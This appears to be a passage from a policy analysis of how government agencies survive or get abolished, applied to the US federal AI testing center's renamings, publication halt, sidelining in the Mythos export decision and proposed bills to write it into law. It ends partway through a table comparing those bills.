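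In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied programs instead of agencies. They followed every domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and separated programs that died from those that were merged or restructured. A Congress was more likely to cut, restructure or end a program if its party makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the program. The effect of party therefore remains when mergers are not counted as deaths.

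In Britain, a new minister can be enough to end an agency, even without a change of party. A study of British executive agencies, which are semi-separate units of government departments, found that from 1989 to 2012 ministers tended to end agencies created by earlier ministers. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to close, and replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Media attention made ministers more eager to make visible changes of their own. Publicity can win an agency defenders, but it apparently also makes ministers more inclined to abolish it.

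The New Deal bodies fit the party explanation poorly. Democrats created all of them, and 83% of those that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress. More than half were gone within 12 years, before there was a Republican president or Congress. A party can evidently lose interest in an agency it created in an emergency once the emergency is over.

### How risk changes with age

The economist Anthony Downs, writing in the 1960s, thought that an agency's risk of being abolished is highest when it is new and falls as it gets older, because it gains clients who will defend it.

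Carpenter and Lewis instead predicted that the risk of abolition would start low, rise as failures came to light, and fall again as the surviving agencies proved themselves. Politicians learn about a new agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal, a disaster or open defiance. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, it makes sense for them to wait for more evidence.

In the raw data, the risk of abolition peaks at about five years. In the paper's main fitted models, it peaks somewhere between five and 12. But the evidence that the risk starts low is weaker than the paper suggests. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference between the first and fifth years is barely significant at the 10% level, and the estimate for year 19 is slightly higher than the one for year five. New agencies seem to have a short period of low risk, followed by a decade of higher risk.

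Their theory also implies that closures should follow soon after visible failures. They did not test this, but they give an example. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and gave part of its work to a new Office of Thrift Supervision. In 2010, after the next banking crisis, it abolished that office too. An AI testing body would fail in a similar way if it found no serious problem in a model that then did serious harm.

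### A young agency without a statute

The US federal center is about three years old and has no statute of its own. It began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. Since January 2025 it has faced a Republican president and, in 2025 and 2026, a Republican Congress. If we take Carpenter and Lewis's numbers literally, its yearly risk of closure rose about fivefold. Its survival is not very surprising, because even at a 20% yearly risk it would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of lasting two years.

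The calculation is rough, because the data end in 1997 and the center is an unusual agency. But age, legal basis and a change of president all support the same conclusion.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for a statute on practical grounds, because AI governance that depends on a cooperative president is brittle. President Trump rescinded President Biden's main executive order on AI within a week of taking office, yet the testing center outlived that order by nearly two years. Even when the executive branch can close a body on its own, it can choose to keep it because the body has become useful for something else.

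It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from the statute itself. Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has strong support, so statutory agencies might last longer even if the law had no effect. Boin and colleagues partly dealt with this by choosing agencies that the same president and party had created within four years. The 25 created by law lasted an average of 36.9 years, compared with 22.8 for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged 8.5 years, but the eight set up for emergency relief averaged about the same, 8.1 years. If these were largely the same agencies, they may have ended early because their work was temporary.

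A statute can also protect an agency by giving it more duties. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) describes the Federal Energy Administration, a temporary body created after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Congress kept passing energy laws and had nowhere else to send the work, so the agency acquired responsibility for oil price controls, emergency reserves, appliance labels and fuel-efficiency standards. By 1976, when the agency's authority was about to expire, the article said these duties had made abolition "virtually impossible." The next year Congress abolished the agency and moved its duties to the new Department of Energy.

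### What the counts leave out

None of these studies tests Huntington's theory directly, because nobody has measured political support for hundreds of agencies over fifty years. Carpenter and Lewis considered doing so but decided that collecting the data would be too much work. A change of the party in power is a rough substitute for measuring support. It shows that an agency's original opponents may have come to power, but not whether the agency has since won them over or gained other supporters.

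Huntington also thought that agencies had to adapt to survive. A later analysis of 142 independent federal agencies found that those that adapted proactively had a higher risk of termination, although staying the same did not clearly help either. Adapting may itself raise the risk, or agencies may try hardest to change when they are already in trouble.

Few of the agencies in the data resemble an AI testing body. Lewis excluded research institutions, advisory commissions and any office too small to be listed in the government directory. Those exclusions would probably remove most small expert bodies.

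The counts also miss agencies that survive only in name. Carpenter and Lewis excluded de facto termination, in which budget cuts leave an agency open but useless. They argue that this is rare and usually comes before formal abolition. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, which lost most of its staff and budget but kept its statute, is an example of the kind of case they exclude. Their argument may hold over fifty years, but a safety agency that does nothing useful for its last ten years has failed long before the counts record its closure.

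Two agencies whose politics are well documented give a better idea of what the numbers leave out.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. The office belonged to the legislative branch, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Committees asked it to study subjects such as nuclear waste, missile defense and medical technology, but it could not regulate anyone. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million, roughly twice what the US AI center gets now.

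In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising to shrink the government. Congress would have found it hard to ask other agencies to accept cuts without cutting its own offices, and this office was small enough to close quickly. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its original job. The Democratic majority had allowed that expansion.

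Some members of both parties tried to save the office. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the funding. The office closed in September 1995.

The office had done its work reasonably well, and the people who used the work valued it. But they were committee members and their aides, who had many other things to fight for and could get advice elsewhere. No industry depended on the office, and few voters had heard of it. Its reports were public and free, so anyone could benefit from them without defending the office.

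The usual protections did not help much either. The office had a statute and was 23 years old, well past the most dangerous age in the data. A Democratic president faced a new Republican majority in Congress, and divided government normally makes agencies safer. But this office worked for Congress, and the new majority controlled Congress's own budget. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office could reopen if Congress funded it. According to Asterisk, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis have introduced a bipartisan bill to revive it, partly because of AI.

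An expert body can also make enemies by doing its job. Lewis describes the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which Eisenhower's agriculture secretary broke up in the 1950s, transferring its functions to two other agencies in his department. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and angered southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had opposed it throughout.

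### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The Atomic Energy Commission had the supporters that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked. Congress created it in 1946 to run the country's nuclear program, and in 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. The Commission then had to help the new industry grow while deciding whether its reactors were safe. The companies that built and bought reactors supported the Commission, as did the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional committee that oversaw it.

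This worked well for the Commission while few other people were interested in nuclear power. In the late 1960s, utilities ordered dozens of large reactors, and many more communities were near a proposed plant. Environmental groups began to challenge licenses. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. Critics could now argue that an agency responsible for promoting reactors had a reason to play down such doubts.

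The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons. Distrust of the old arrangement was one cause of the split. Another was that President Nixon wanted a large agency for energy research after the oil embargo. The split therefore gave something both to people who wanted more nuclear power and to those who wanted stricter safety.

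Industry support protected the Atomic Energy Commission for two decades, but once outsiders began to pay attention, that support became the main argument against the agency. Huntington saw a danger in relying on the railroads, a declining industry, but the Commission was abolished while the nuclear industry was growing. The US federal center that tests AI models is open to the same criticism as the Commission because it also promotes the American AI industry.

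In Lewis's terms the Atomic Energy Commission died. Most of its safety staff simply went to work for the new regulator.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its money from the companies it regulates, so cutting its budget saves taxpayers very little. In 1990, Congress required the Commission to recover nearly all of its costs through fees, and a 2019 law kept that requirement with some exceptions. Each operating reactor pays an annual fee of about $5 million, and companies also pay by the hour when the Commission reviews their applications.

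Congress still decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, even though the agency collects fees from the companies it regulates. The fees also give those companies a strong interest in keeping the agency small, since they pay for every extra inspector. A 2019 law capped the annual fee for operating reactors. If AI developers had to pay for their own regulator, they would probably ask for a similar cap.

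The fees have not protected the Commission from presidents either. A bipartisan law of 2024 had already required it to rewrite its mission statement so that safety regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went much further. It required the Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, rewrite its regulations, reconsider its radiation limits and reorganize, with staff cuts in some areas. The next month Trump dismissed one of its Democratic commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

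Reactor owners have good reason to want a regulator that the public trusts, because an accident at one plant can turn people against all of them. They have also complained for years that licensing is slow and expensive, which the order promised to fix. Some of its aims are reasonable, since nobody benefits when a safe reactor waits years for a license. But a company benefits from faster licensing immediately, while the loss of public trust might not hurt it until after an accident. The Commission therefore cannot count on the industry to defend its independence, even though doing so would be in the industry's long-term interest.

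## The US federal center for AI testing, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US federal center for AI testing has no statute, no income from fees and no power to refuse a license.

### A testing body created by executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute and put it in NIST, which the order had assigned much of the technical work. Congress took no part, and the order appears in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* only in a note to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which predates the institute by almost three years.

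The order's one compulsory element used a 1950 law on defense production to make developers report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department. The institute itself relied entirely on voluntary agreements, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign them. Both companies presumably saw some advantage in signing, since the government would test their models for free and they could tell critics that someone outside the company had examined the models.

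The institute also hired from these companies, because hardly anyone else had experience with such systems. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI models to do what their makers intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Hiring from the companies gave the government skills it could not have developed quickly by itself, but it also meant that the center's staff were testing the products of former employers, and perhaps of future ones. Nobody has shown that these ties softened a finding, but the center has published so few findings on American models that outsiders would struggle to tell.

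The institute also had a much wider group of potential supporters. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organizations to advise on how to measure AI safety. Its membership grew from about 200 to about 280. But NIST never made the group's meetings, goals or results public, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and in May 2026 the agency relaunched the consortium without "Safety" in its name. There is little sign that the members ever spoke up for the institute, though the backing of 280 organizations would have made it hard to pressure.

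### The first renaming

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute stayed in NIST and kept its funding. For some months it was unclear what the new administration wanted from it. The institute did not take part in the Paris AI summit that February. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the institute a new name and largely unchanged duties.

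The new name, CAISI, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, also dropped the word "safety." Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He had been more practical a week earlier, when he said that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Those remarks fairly describe a testing body, and are close to what the institute had been doing under Biden.

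In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie credits support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public for the center's survival under an administration hostile to the old safety agenda. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for the center and so has reason to find it popular. Industry support is easy to believe, though, because Lutnick made the center the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and a developer would rather deal with one friendly office than with several suspicious ones.

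### Anthropic, Collin Burns and a deleted announcement

Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose." Anthropic refused. The administration then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That label normally applies to suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems.

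In April the dispute with Anthropic seems to have reached the testing center. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and the White House forced him out four days later. AP describes this as a firing. A Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials attributed this to the dispute. Transformer also gives the dispute as part of the reason. These accounts may all come from the same few unnamed officials, so the motive is likely but not certain.

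If the accounts are right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. A center that needs people who have worked on frontier models can recruit from perhaps half a dozen companies, and each company's opponents will also oppose the people hired from it. Hiring from elsewhere avoids this problem. The next director, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, but he lasted only about three months, so having no ties to a developer did not make the position secure either.

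On May 5 the center announced testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public description of how the testing works. Developers give the center models before release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions.

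The announcement disappeared from the government's website before the end of the month. The Hindustan Times reported that the White House had told the center to take it down while an executive order on AI was being finished. The agreements seem to have stayed in effect, since press reports in July still listed all three companies among those the center works with.

Outside testers can get a model with its safeguards removed only if the developer wants to provide one. The center therefore sees more than a stricter agency might, but only as long as a handful of companies find the arrangement worthwhile. The deletion shows that the center also needs the consent of the White House, because the White House can make even a voluntary agreement awkward to mention.

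### The order of June 2

Trump postponed signing the order in May, hours before the ceremony, saying that he disliked parts of it and worried about competition with China. A draft would have given the government 90 days to study new models before release and put the NSA in charge of classified evaluations, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the final text was almost identical to a draft that had leaked on May 22. The final order gave the government up to 30 days of access, down from 90.

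The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work as follows:

- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack.
- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models." He consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Pentagon.
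- The same three agencies design a voluntary framework under which developers provide early access to such models and help choose the "trusted partners" who get them next.
- The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

The order does not mention the testing center. It gives the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, a consulting role in designing the process and the framework, but no role in deciding which models are covered. A national-security memo that the White House published around the same time also left the center out of its section on AI threats.

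Some officials in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order told a new group to do what the center was already doing. The two roles overlap only partly. The new process is limited to cyber capabilities, while the center also tests whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons. The center's official duties are to lead unclassified evaluations, and the order sets up a classified one. The two could have worked side by side, with the NSA handling classified information and the center telling developers and the public what it safely could.

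There is also a decent case for giving the NSA a large role. It knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency, and it does not rely on AI companies for its budget or reputation. A former official told CyberScoop that when intelligence agencies looked at earlier models, the companies did a lot of "hand holding" and explained what the model was expected to do. Agencies that could take a model away and test it themselves would depend less on the developers. But they would still need the developers to hand the model over, because the order, like the center, relies on consent.

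The White House finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, roughly on schedule, and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive, though outsiders could not verify that.

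### The halt to publication

Within days of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The center kept testing, and the people who described the instruction to the Journal said the halt on publishing was to last while the administration implemented the order.

The case for secrecy is that a report on what a model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker choose a tool. That could justify withholding details, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a whole series of reports, which the center had been publishing for some time without anyone pointing to harm. If the halt was meant to last only while the new system was being set up, it should have ended, or at least loosened, once the framework was ready in August. AP found it still in place in November, though the center had published one assessment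 of a Chinese model in the meantime.

The center's assigned job is unclassified testing, and this comes close to taking that job away. If the center can't publish, its results go to the same few officials who receive the NSA's, and they may well wonder why they need both.

OpenAI publicly asked for more money and support for the center in a policy blueprint in early June, and it also talked to officials about preserving the center's power. It had its own reason to do so. Analysts told the Journal that developers feared national-security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release, and by comparison the center was a familiar and fairly lenient examiner. The railroads had defended the Interstate Commerce Commission on similar grounds when presidents tried to put it under someone else's control, and they usually won. OpenAI did not get the halt lifted. The railroads could argue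 their case in Senate hearings and win a vote, but the center exists by executive decision, and the halt was not put to a vote.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26, seventeen days after the Journal's story. Some accounts date the letter June 30 because his office made it public that day in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). AP wrongly puts the first questions from Congress in August, probably thinking of an August 13 letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China.

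Budd and Khanna asked for somewhat different things. Budd (2026) praised the NSA, asked that the center be allowed to keep working alongside it, and wanted its research published "to the extent possible." He argued that published tests aid competitiveness because they help American developers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026) complained about the lack of a permanent director and about missing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The center therefore has defenders in both parties, but in public they talk a good deal about China. Their support is useful, but it gives an administration little reason to publish anything on the faults of American models, and the center could do much of what they ask by testing only foreign ones.

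### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, three days after the story about the halt. An earlier version of Mythos had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that went unnoticed for 27 years, and had helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities in a version of its Firefox browser, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos only to selected partners, and a government might reasonably worry about who else would get to use its successor.

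The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a license before certain technology reaches foreigners. A U.S. House letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described this as a significant new use of the law. Foreign users of a service that anyone can join are hard to distinguish from American ones, so an export rule can also restrict release to the American public. Export controls could therefore work like a licensing law for AI models, which the federal government does not have.

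The center should have had a prominent role in this episode. The Commerce Department contains both the office that administers export controls and the office that tests frontier models. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and someone reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do.

The decision was made elsewhere. Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser, Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Several business leaders had a say, and Lutnick apparently had less of one, although the order came from his department. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions, which Transformer repeats, has seven names on it:

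| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary |
| Jeffrey Kessler | Commerce undersecretary for industry and security |
| Will Scharf | White House staff secretary |
| Richard Walters | White House deputy chief of staff |
| Walker Barrett | Presidential policy assistant |

Nobody from NIST is on the list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and the restrictions were temporary.

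Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and Transformer favors giving the center more power, so some caution is sensible. It remains possible that the center's tests alarmed someone and so started the whole affair. But a different kind of evidence, a letter to the administration from the five Democratic senators who complained of a "black-box" process, supports the same conclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) names the senators as Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. Their U.S. Senate letter (2026) went to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, and to Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross, but not to NIST or the center.

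It is reasonable for a testing body to supply measurements and leave such decisions to people who answer to voters, who can weigh the results against trade and diplomacy. But this only works if those people want the measurements, and on this occasion they seem to have decided largely without them. In their documentation for models from that period, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The center may have found some that the companies could not mention, given the classified work and the halt. Either way, it got no public credit that it could have used to argue for its budget.

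The administration also treated two companies differently. It issued a legal order to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. At about the same time, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and later approved it. Differences between the models might explain this. Published assessments of both models by a neutral tester would have helped settle the question, but the administration had just stopped the center from publishing any.

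Because the center relies on companies' consent, it can lose access to models when the government turns against one of its partners. Anthropic lets government scientists examine its unreleased models with the safeguards off. If it comes to think that their findings could be used in a political fight, it has good reason to show them less, and the center could not prevent that. Any other company that thinks it might be next has the same reason. There is no evidence that Anthropic has pulled back, and its need to repair relations with Washington may lead it to share more.

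### Fall's departure

The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's resignation in July, according to Financial Express. Arvind Raman has been the acting head since then. He was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he took over NIST.

Raman's double role accidentally gave the center direct access to the new process, because the June order provides for consulting the Commerce Department only through the director of NIST. The center will have that access only as long as Raman holds both posts.

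### Ten million dollars, or fifteen

The center has a yearly appropriation of $10 million and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies pay for new technology. The center is spending about $5 million of the loan a year over two years, so Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

This explains why sources disagree about how far the center's funding lags behind Britain's. AP puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer writes that the British institute gets almost six times as much. Both figures are consistent with a British budget of around $85 million, which is 8.5 times the center's $10 million appropriation and about 5.7 times $15 million. AP's ratio is the better guide to what each country has committed, and Transformer's to what each can spend this year.

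The center's financial position is weaker than it looks because a third of this year's money comes from a loan, which agencies normally have to repay. When the loan runs out, the center will need an extra $5 million a year from Congress to maintain its current budget. If each employee costs $300,000 a year with benefits and overheads, the appropriation would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing, which is a large expense in this kind of work.

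In April, members of the U.S. House (2026) urged their colleagues to increase funding for NIST and the center, arguing that both support American innovation and the president's own plans for AI. OpenAI also wants this increase. So far, this support has required little of the supporters. Hardly anyone in Washington speaks against the center's budget, which is tiny by federal standards, yet it stays at $10 million. In Huntington's terms, the center has little opposition in Congress, but its supporters all have higher priorities.

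### The Super Intelligence Force and the second renaming

The center's latest name comes from an order dated September 29, the day the heads of the large AI companies met Trump and signed a voluntary safety accord. The order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," requires the new wording only as far as the law permits, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Reuters was calling the center CAISSI by October 12, so the name changed between those dates. The change needed no legislation because no law contained the old name. If Congress had written "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" into a statute, the order's legal limit would have protected that name.

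This was the center's third name in three years. A single name change does little harm, but repeated changes can make it harder for companies, scientists and foreign governments to recognize the center's work.

The bigger change came on October 4, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. None of these six people works for the Commerce Department.

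The Force's announced tasks are to keep the country ahead in AI and to deal with industry, consumers, religious groups and others, but not to test models. Its members have powers in their other jobs, since the FTC can investigate companies and the Pentagon can stop buying from them. So at least three groups in Washington might now make decisions about a frontier model: the NSA and its partners under the June order, the Commerce Department through export controls, and the Force through its tie to the president. The center at most advises the first two, and has no announced connection with the Force.

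Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told AP that appointing Clayton and Michael was a way of treating model safety as a matter of national security, which needs secrecy and executive discretion. That approach gives less attention to privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. It is hard to see how a civilian office that publishes its results would fit this approach.

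### Closer to the White House

The plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials became public about a week after Trump announced the Force. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. In November, AP's sources described an informal reporting arrangement that sounds looser, which may be a later stage of the same plan or another description of it.

There is a reasonable case for the move. People close to the president settled the Mythos affair, and the center had little say because it wasn't close to him. In Britain, the testing institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in Transformer's view, such links are one reason the institute carries more weight in government. An office whose findings reach the president's staff on the day of a decision could do more for safety than one that publishes an excellent report a month later.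 The center might also find it easier to ask for money, and it is small enough that one powerful patron could greatly increase its budget.

But Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing. If its staff report to him, they may get a better hearing in private, but they are unlikely to be allowed to publish again. An informal arrangement would also leave little record if anyone toned down the findings. Closeness to these two men does not necessarily mean closeness to the president, since neither is among the named leaders of the new Force. Moving three people to another building also does not change the center's funding, which Congress provides through NIST.

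The arrangement may also be older than it looks. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official told The Information in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly six months earlier, which would be in about April, when Burns lost his job. The official may have wanted to spread the blame, so this account is uncertain. If it is true, the White House was already helping to run the center when the announcement was deleted, publication stopped and Fall resigned, and by November its involvement had brought the center neither a permanent director nor a larger appropriation.

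## Attempts to write the US center into law

Officials could rename the US federal center, stop its reports and leave it out of decisions without asking Congress, because no statute prevented them. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several bills to change that. A committee unanimously approved the simplest one, but none had become law by early December.

### What a statute would protect

The simplest proposal is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would require the commerce secretary to keep a testing center inside NIST, so a secretary could no longer close the center alone. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

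The bill would also set the center's duties in law. The director would have to test frontier systems from both American companies and foreign adversaries, so an administration could not lawfully confine the center to Chinese models. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. Nobody from the center was on the list of officials who first discussed Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and this requirement would have given the director a good argument for being included.

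The clause on publication is weaker. Under it, the director "may" publish evaluations, so the halt of June 2026 would have been legal if the director had complied. The center could not publish information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. If this had been law in June, Anthropic might have argued that the Commerce Department could not base export restrictions on the center's tests.

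The secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no Senate vote, fixed term or protection against dismissal. The bill sets a three-month deadline for the first appointment but none for filling later vacancies, which have been the center's recent trouble.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, double the current appropriation, but appropriators would not have to provide it. The authorization could also make it harder to fund the center above that level. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requested $27 million for the center, according to the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress). If appropriators provided that amount, a House member could object to the part above $20 million, unless the House waived its rule against exceeding authorized amounts.

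The law would also expire five years after enactment. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies with a statute were much less likely to end, but they excluded temporary agencies from their data, so their result may not apply to a center whose statute has an end date.

### The president's power to fire

Congress used to be able to give a regulator stronger protection by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for most other commissions.

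President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices sided with Trump. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to him, and he cannot hold them to account unless he can fire them. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

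The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the powers the Court counted as executive, including issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator with real authority would probably need at least one of these. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their removal protections because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency could not claim. The three dissenters complained that the majority had upset a practice going back to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

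The decision changes little for the center because its director works under the commerce secretary, whom the president could already fire. The Court did not decide whether the president may directly remove lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, but the White House forced out Collin Burns without a ruling on that question.

The ruling has a larger effect on future proposals. The Court said that an agency with no executive power might fall outside its rule. A body that only tests models might qualify for this exception, but a regulator that could block a model almost certainly would not. Congress may therefore be unable to make an AI agency both powerful and independent.

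Congress could still require Senate confirmation of more officials, minimum attendance for a commission's votes, or supermajorities that need a vote from the minority party, all options listed by the Congressional Research Service. For a testing center, a duty to publish results by a fixed date might help more, since it would bind any director. But the Pentagon's weapons-testing office had a legal duty to post its annual reports and took them down anyway. Such a duty only works if someone in Congress is prepared to confront an agency that ignores it.

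### The other proposals

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the broadest proposal, a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create the center by statute and have licensed private organizations audit frontier developers. The center would analyze the audit reports, giving it information beyond what companies volunteer.

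The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The draft defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

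*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, says Obernolte's summer bill would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The report does not name the bill, but the description fits the June draft.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

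Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The center's main role under the bill would be to develop voluntary practices with industry. Only the center and the company concerned could see material the company had marked confidential. This would stop White House officials from using it in a political fight, but it could also shut out evaluators from other agencies, who now take part in some tests. The bill would also require NIST to consult a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups every quarter and report each year on what its members had contributed; the existing consortium has never made its results public.

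The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, would assign mandatory review to the National Security Agency. MeriTalk reports that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. MeriTalk does not list the Science Committee, whose members have defended the center most actively.

| Bill | Sponsors | Money for the center | Powers over developers | Position in early December 2026 |
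|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte (R), with support from both parties | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None | Unanimous approval in House Science in June |
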